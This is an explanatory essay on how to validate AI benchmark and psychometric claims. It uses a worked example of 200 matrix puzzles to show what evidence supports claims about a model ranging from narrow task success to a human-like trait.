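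Sühr and colleagues want researchers to stop giving human tests to AI systems. They call it an "ontological error" to treat a language model's score as a measure of the human trait before anyone has validated the test again on language models. The test may also measure the wrong trait. Anxiety, for example, may be useless for describing how models differ, and some important differences between models may not correspond to any human trait.

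They also object that many studies could hardly have refuted the theories they tested. They want researchers to put their theories in what the psychologist Paul Meehl called "grave danger" of refutation. Their example is the saliency map, a picture that highlights the parts of an image that supposedly led a program to its answer. Early saliency maps looked convincing until researchers got similar ones from programs with random settings, which had learned nothing. A human-looking personality profile is equally weak evidence if a model whose answers don't depend on the questions would produce one too.

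Sühr and colleagues argue that publicity about bar exam scores encourages people to trust chatbots too much, and they mention three lawyers whom a judge in Wyoming sanctioned for citing cases that an AI had made up. This incident shows the danger of relying on a chatbot for legal work, but it doesn't show that exam scores led the lawyers to rely on one.

But a test written for AI can still be invalid. Contreras built a questionnaire around the habits of language models, and it failed to predict how they behaved. Sühr and colleagues themselves list problems that test makers would have to solve first, such as defining a representative sample of models. One public leaderboard lists about 4,500 models, but many of them derive from a handful of others. Sühr and colleagues' argument is also compatible with using a human test that passes validation on models, because they object to transferring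 human traits without substantial evidence.

### Keeping human tests under conditions

Löhn, Kiehne and colleagues (2024), in *Is Machine Psychology here?*, take the rules that psychologists already follow and adapt them to language models. They arrive at seven requirements:

- The scores are reliable for models, including when the wording changes.
- Evidence supports the intended interpretation.
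- The format suits the test taker.
- The model has not seen the test material.
- The test is valid for every model in a comparison.
- Any translation is valid too.
- Other researchers can see and repeat the whole procedure.

Researchers can get perfect test–retest reliability just by setting the temperature to zero, but the resulting answers represent only a small part of the model's behaviour.

Löhn and colleagues then examined 25 studies from 2022 and 2023 that used 34 psychological tests. None of the studies provided evidence of meeting all the requirements, even though the reviewers gave credit for any evidence at all. Of the ten studies that compared several models, only one thoroughly checked the test's validity for each model. Only two studies fully met the last requirement, mainly because most used commercial models that the developer could withdraw.

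The requirements can also conflict. Nine studies changed the test items to make it less likely that models had seen them, but a changed item needs new evidence of validity. Löhn and colleagues found such evidence in only one of the nine, a study of anxiety whose reworded items gave results similar to those of the originals. A researcher may therefore have to choose between well-validated items that models have probably seen and new items that nobody has validated.

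This problem is much less serious for puzzles than for personality questionnaires. Anyone can check whether a new puzzle has one right answer and easily try it out on people. For psychological traits, Löhn and colleagues advise against comparing people's scores with models' scores for now and suggest that models may need constructs of their own, a position close to that of Sühr and colleagues.

### Rating the questions instead of the test takers

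Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, propose a way to estimate a model's abilities without comparing it to other test takers. They wrote rubrics for rating questions on 18 kinds of demand. Eleven concern general capabilities such as logical reasoning, and five concern areas of knowledge. The other two are how unusual a question is and how long it takes, which make a question harder without requiring more ability.

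Each scale runs from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more. The story about Sally's marble might score 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for reasoning about quantities. GPT-4o used the rubrics to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. Its ratings agreed well with the ones human raters settled on after discussion (0.86 on an index where 0.7 counts as good).

Fifteen models then answered the questions. For each scale, the researchers plotted how a model's success rate fell as the demand rose, using only questions on which no other demand was higher. They defined the model's ability as the demand level at which it would succeed half the time. The curve resembles those used in item response theory, but a question's difficulty comes from the rubric rather than from other test takers' results.

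An ability in this sense stays the same when the mix of questions changes. In an earlier version of the paper, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) give the example of Llama 3.1 405B, which answered 62% of a set of science questions correctly and had an estimated ability of 4.3. Adding hundreds of copies of the hardest questions would lower its accuracy to below 40% but leave its ability at 4.3.

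The scales also predict results on single questions. For each model, the researchers trained a simple program to estimate the chance of a right answer from the question's ratings. They calculated how often the program gave a higher chance to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing would score 0.5, as would giving every question the model's average accuracy. The program scored 0.84 on familiar kinds of task, 0.81 on tasks left out of its training and 0.75 when entire benchmarks were left out. A much larger program, trained on the text of the questions, did about as well on familiar tasks but scored only 0.79 on new tasks.

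A lead of 0.02 is small, though Zhou and colleagues report that it grew on new benchmarks. Those benchmarks also consisted of written questions with definite answers, so the result does not show that the scales can predict how a model will do in a job.

This method also still relies on human norms. To make a 3 on one scale comparable to a 3 on another, the researchers aimed for level $l$ to contain questions that about one person in $10^{\,l-1}$ could answer, or one in 100 at level 3 and one in 1,000 at level 4. They used this as a rule of thumb and did not test it on people. A model's ability score doesn't depend on which other models took the test, but the scale depends on an estimate of what people find hard. Different things may be hard for models, as Galatzer-Levy and colleagues saw with rare words. Still, these 15 models generally succeeded less often as the rated demands rose, so the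 ratings also provide information about what is hard for models.

The method does not attribute human traits to models. Zhou and colleagues state that they do not assume people and AI systems have the same structure of capabilities. Their scales also do not measure what a model tends to do when it could act in several ways, although *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) uses the rubrics in work on measuring such tendencies.

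### Using tests only to rank models

A more modest proposal is to treat a test as a contest between models. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt makes the case for this in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025), which Sühr and colleagues discuss. Hardt argues that benchmarks have driven progress because researchers were free to use any method that improved the score. Rankings have also been surprisingly stable. When Recht and colleagues recreated the test sets of two well-known image benchmarks, the models' accuracy changed but their order stayed the same. A leaderboard can therefore be useful even if nobody can say what an accuracy of 80% means.

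Sühr and colleagues accept this use of benchmarks but point out that rankings are stable only among models trained on the same data. In other cases, researchers have found that accuracy on a test and accuracy on a new version of it can be unrelated or even inversely related. Developers train the leading language models on different data, so the models' ranking on one test may not hold on another. A comparison between a model and people is even less likely to hold.

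A ranking also can't show whether the best model is good enough. A hospital choosing software needs to know how often the software will make mistakes on that hospital's cases, and the top model may still make too many. The scales that Zhou and colleagues propose are more useful for this because they give an estimate for each new question.

### Four claims about one score

These proposals conflict less than they seem to, because they mostly concern different claims. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), whose lead author also co-wrote the paper by Sühr and colleagues, starts validation from the claim being made. Suppose an AI system can solve problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Someone might conclude that it can also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook, or that it reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert. The first claim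 concerns something directly measurable, while the second concerns a construct and requires much more evidence. Under this framework, a test too narrow to measure reasoning can still support a narrower claim.

Suppose researchers write 200 new matrix puzzles. Each is a three-by-three grid of shapes with one cell empty, followed by eight possible answers. A model solves 190 of them, or 95%. This result could support any of four claims, from weak to strong, if the researchers supply the evidence listed in the table.

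| What the researchers must show | It solved these puzzles | It can solve puzzles of this kind | It has more of this ability than another model | It has the trait that people have |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An exact claim and correct scoring | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Similar results with new puzzles and wordings | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Preconditions that held | – | Only to explain failures | Yes, for both models | Yes |
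| No rival route to the answers | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Prediction of behaviour outside the test | – | – | If the ability extends beyond puzzles | Yes |
| A structure or mechanism shared with people | – | – | – | Yes |

### Stating the claim and checking the scoring

"The model can reason" is too vague to test. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, recommend four levels of description. The first is the broad idea of reasoning, and the second is an explicit definition, such as "finding the rules that relate the shapes in a grid and using them to fill the empty cell". The third is the instrument, here the 200 puzzles and their answer key, and the fourth is the individual results. Wallach and colleagues observe that AI researchers often skip the second level.

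Skipping this step is risky with a word like "reasoning". Stanford HAI's *Smart Enough to Do Math, Dumb Enough to Fail* (2026) describes a workshop where researchers moved around the room to show how far they agreed with provocative statements about AI. There was almost no consensus on how to define reasoning in AI systems, or on whether these systems reason at all.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined how benchmark designers handle such problems. Twenty-nine experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading AI conferences. About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. About 53% gave some evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to. These percentages are approximate, because experts who reviewed the same paper agreed only moderately.

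Exact wording also lets a result count against the claim. Further testing could disprove the claim that a model solves at least 90% of puzzles with up to three rules at its first attempt, whereas almost any score is consistent with the claim that the model can reason.

The phrase "at its first attempt" makes a large difference to the score. Suppose a model has a 63% chance of solving each puzzle, and the researchers give it three independent attempts and count any success. The expected score is

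$$1 - (1 - 0.63)^3 \approx 0.95$$

so the same 95% could come from a much weaker model. Leaving out failed runs has a similar effect. If the model also refused 20 other puzzles, its score is 190 out of 220, or 86%.

An answer key can also be wrong, for example when a second rule fits the grid equally well but gives a different answer. A program that extracts the model's choice from a long reply may pick up an option that the model mentioned and rejected. The researchers can check for these errors by marking a sample of replies by hand. If the new marks differ much from the old ones, even the weakest claim, that the model solved 95% of these puzzles, is false.

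### New puzzles and new wordings

To claim that the model can solve puzzles of this kind, the researchers have to treat the 200 puzzles as a sample from a larger set. If the model gets 190 of the 200 right, or 95%, a standard calculation puts its true success rate between about 91% and 97%. If it gets 19 out of 20 right, also 95%, the range is 76% to 99%. Only 16% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed included uncertainty estimates or statistical tests.

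The calculation assumes that each puzzle was drawn independently from the larger set. If the researchers made all 200 from ten templates by changing the shapes and colours, ten rules may have been enough to solve them all, and the true range is much wider.

The sample may also be unrepresentative. Bean and colleagues found that at least 27% of benchmarks relied partly on whatever data was easy to get. Their example is a mathematics competition that bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A high score wouldn't show that a model can handle awkward numbers. Similarly, if the 200 puzzles never use more than two rules at once, the score is no evidence about puzzles that need four.

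The researchers should also decide in advance which changes shouldn't affect the score, such as reordering the answers, changing their letter labels or rephrasing the instructions. They can then ask another team to write 200 puzzles from the same description. If the score drops to 70% on the new puzzles or after one of those changes, the model can't reliably solve puzzles of this kind, although it solved the original 200.

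### Preconditions for a fair comparison

A score of 95% is evidence that most preconditions held, because a model that could not see the shapes or follow the instructions would have failed. The preconditions matter more when interpreting the ten failures or comparing the model with another test taker.

Suppose a second model solves 140 of the same puzzles, or 70%. It may be worse at finding rules or worse at seeing the grids. Bean and colleagues recommend testing secondary skills such as vision separately, so the researchers could ask both models to describe the shapes in every cell. If 55 of the second model's 60 failures are on puzzles that it also describes wrongly, the gap is mostly due to vision. If the gap closed once both models received correct written descriptions of the grids, that would be strong evidence against the claim that the first model is better at finding rules.

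Zhou and colleagues show how easily a test can depend on abilities or knowledge it isn't meant to measure. One model they tested scored 61.8% on a set of olympiad mathematics problems and 59.1% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. They rated GPQA as requiring less reasoning than the olympiad problems but far more knowledge of science. Someone who treated both as tests of reasoning would wrongly conclude that GPQA required slightly more of it. Zhou and colleagues also checked whether each of their 20 benchmarks covered a range of levels of the abilities it claimed to measure and made few other demands. None of the benchmarks met both criteria.

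A comparison also needs a large enough gap between the scores. If the second model had solved 186 puzzles, its score would be two points lower, and a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. The researchers would learn more by looking at the puzzles that only one of the models solved.

### Ruling out other routes to the answer

With eight options, a model that guesses would solve about 25 of the 200 puzzles, so guessing can't explain a score of 190, but the answer options might. Test writers often make wrong answers by changing a single feature of the right one, such as its colour, size or shape. The right answer is then the option that has most in common with the others, and a model can find it without looking at the grid. The researchers can test for this by showing the model only the options. If it still gets 60% right, the original score is much weaker evidence of its ability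 to find rules.

Even if the puzzles are new, the model may have practised on others built from the same rules. The questions in GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, were all written from scratch, but models later did significantly worse on a new set of similar questions. Bean and colleagues take this drop as a likely sign of contamination. A good check for the matrix puzzles is to include rules that do not appear in any published set. If the model solves puzzles with familiar rules but fails on those with new ones, it has learned a list of rules and can't work out an unfamiliar one from the grid.

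The model may also have solved the puzzles with the help of a program it wrote to try every rule in a long list. That could be acceptable to someone who wants the puzzles solved, but it would be weaker evidence that the model can find rules without such a list.

### Predicting behaviour outside the test

"More of this ability" usually means more than a higher score on grids of shapes. If the researchers mean an ability to find unfamiliar rules, the higher-scoring model should also be better at tasks such as working out an undocumented file format or the rules of a new card game. They should choose these tasks before they see the results.

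Sühr and colleagues warn that this check can be circular. If a new "intelligence" benchmark correlates with older ones that do not measure intelligence, the correlation is a reason to doubt the new benchmark. All of them may just reflect scale, like the dominant factor that Kearns examined.

The researchers can work out how much of a correlation size alone would explain. Imagine that, across 100 models, puzzle scores correlate at 0.60 with success on the file-format task. If model size correlates at 0.80 with the puzzle scores and 0.75 with the task, and has no other link to either, the expected correlation from size alone is

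$$0.80 \times 0.75 = 0.60$$

The puzzle scores would then predict nothing beyond what the models' sizes already predict. The original correlation, however strong, would no longer support the claim that the puzzles measure an ability useful elsewhere.

If puzzle scores reliably predicted success with file formats, a company could use them to choose its software without settling what reasoning is. How much evidence it needs depends on what could go wrong. Salaudeen and colleagues would accept much less evidence for a claim about reasoning in a puzzle game than for one about reasoning in medical triage, where a mistake could kill someone.

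Few benchmark designers check for this kind of prediction. Bean and colleagues found in their review that 31% of papers compared their benchmark with a more realistic setting, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

### A trait shared with people

The strongest claim, that the model has the trait matrix puzzles measure in people, requires more evidence than a human average on the 200 puzzles. The researchers would need people's answers to each puzzle, and results from both people and models on other tests that are supposed to reflect the trait. They could then test for measurement invariance and check whether the same changes make puzzles harder for both people and models.

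According to Salaudeen and colleagues, GPQA fell short of this standard as a measure of general reasoning. Nobody had compared its scores with those on other explicit tests of reasoning, and it was unclear whether its questions measured reasoning rather than knowledge and memorisation.

The claim that a model and people share a trait is in doubt if different things make the puzzles hard for each. For example, adding a second rule might make a puzzle much harder for people but have no effect on the model, while the model does poorly on rotated shapes that people find easy. These differences would not cast doubt on the model's ability to solve the puzzles.

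A defender of the strong claim may object that a model need not show a human-like pattern. They may define fluid reasoning (the trait that psychologists associate with matrix puzzles) as the ability to find and use unfamiliar rules across many kinds of problem, so anything with this ability has the trait. This definition is reasonable, and evidence from a wide range of new tasks could support the claim that a model meets it. But a person's score is so informative because it is linked with vocabulary, memory and other abilities, and anyone using this definition would have to establish each of these links again for models.

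### Can evidence from inside a model replace human norms?

Borsboom and colleagues held that a test is valid if the trait it is meant to measure exists and causes the scores. Correlations are an indirect way to check this. With a language model, researchers can examine the cause more directly by recording the model's internal activity as it works on a puzzle, then changing part of that activity and running the same puzzle again.

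Suppose researchers find a pattern of activity in a model that appears whenever a puzzle's rule is "one more dot in each column". They replace it with the pattern for "one fewer dot" and leave the puzzle unchanged. If the model now picks the answer with one fewer dot, and equally large changes elsewhere have no such effect, this is strong evidence that the model was using a representation of the rule. If it still gives the original answer, the pattern probably played little part in how it solved the puzzle.

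An experiment like this would be most useful for ruling out other routes to the answer. A model that picks the option with the most common features wouldn't need the rule, and its internal activity might differ from that of a model using the rule even if both gave the same 190 answers. Internal evidence could also help researchers predict performance on other tasks. If the same activity is involved when the model continues a series of numbers, they have a reason to expect success on both tasks, which they can test by disrupting the activity.

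Human norms provide some information that no evidence about a model's internal workings can. To find out whether 95% is better than most people would score, researchers have to give the puzzles to people. Knowing exactly how the model reached its answers wouldn't show how well people do.

Internal evidence has a different limitation when the claim is that a model and humans share a trait. Even a complete account of the model would not be enough, because researchers would need to compare it with the processes behind people's answers. Löhn and colleagues point out that these processes are also hard to investigate, and that researchers can at best approximate them.

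The result would also depend on how much detail the comparison includes. A person and a model might both find a rule, keep track of it and apply it to the empty cell, so their methods would be the same in outline. In finer detail, brain cells and a language model's calculations have little in common. Researchers would have to decide which level of detail matters for the trait, and they can't decide that by looking inside the model. Methods that are similar in outline may be enough for reasoning but not for a trait like anxiety.
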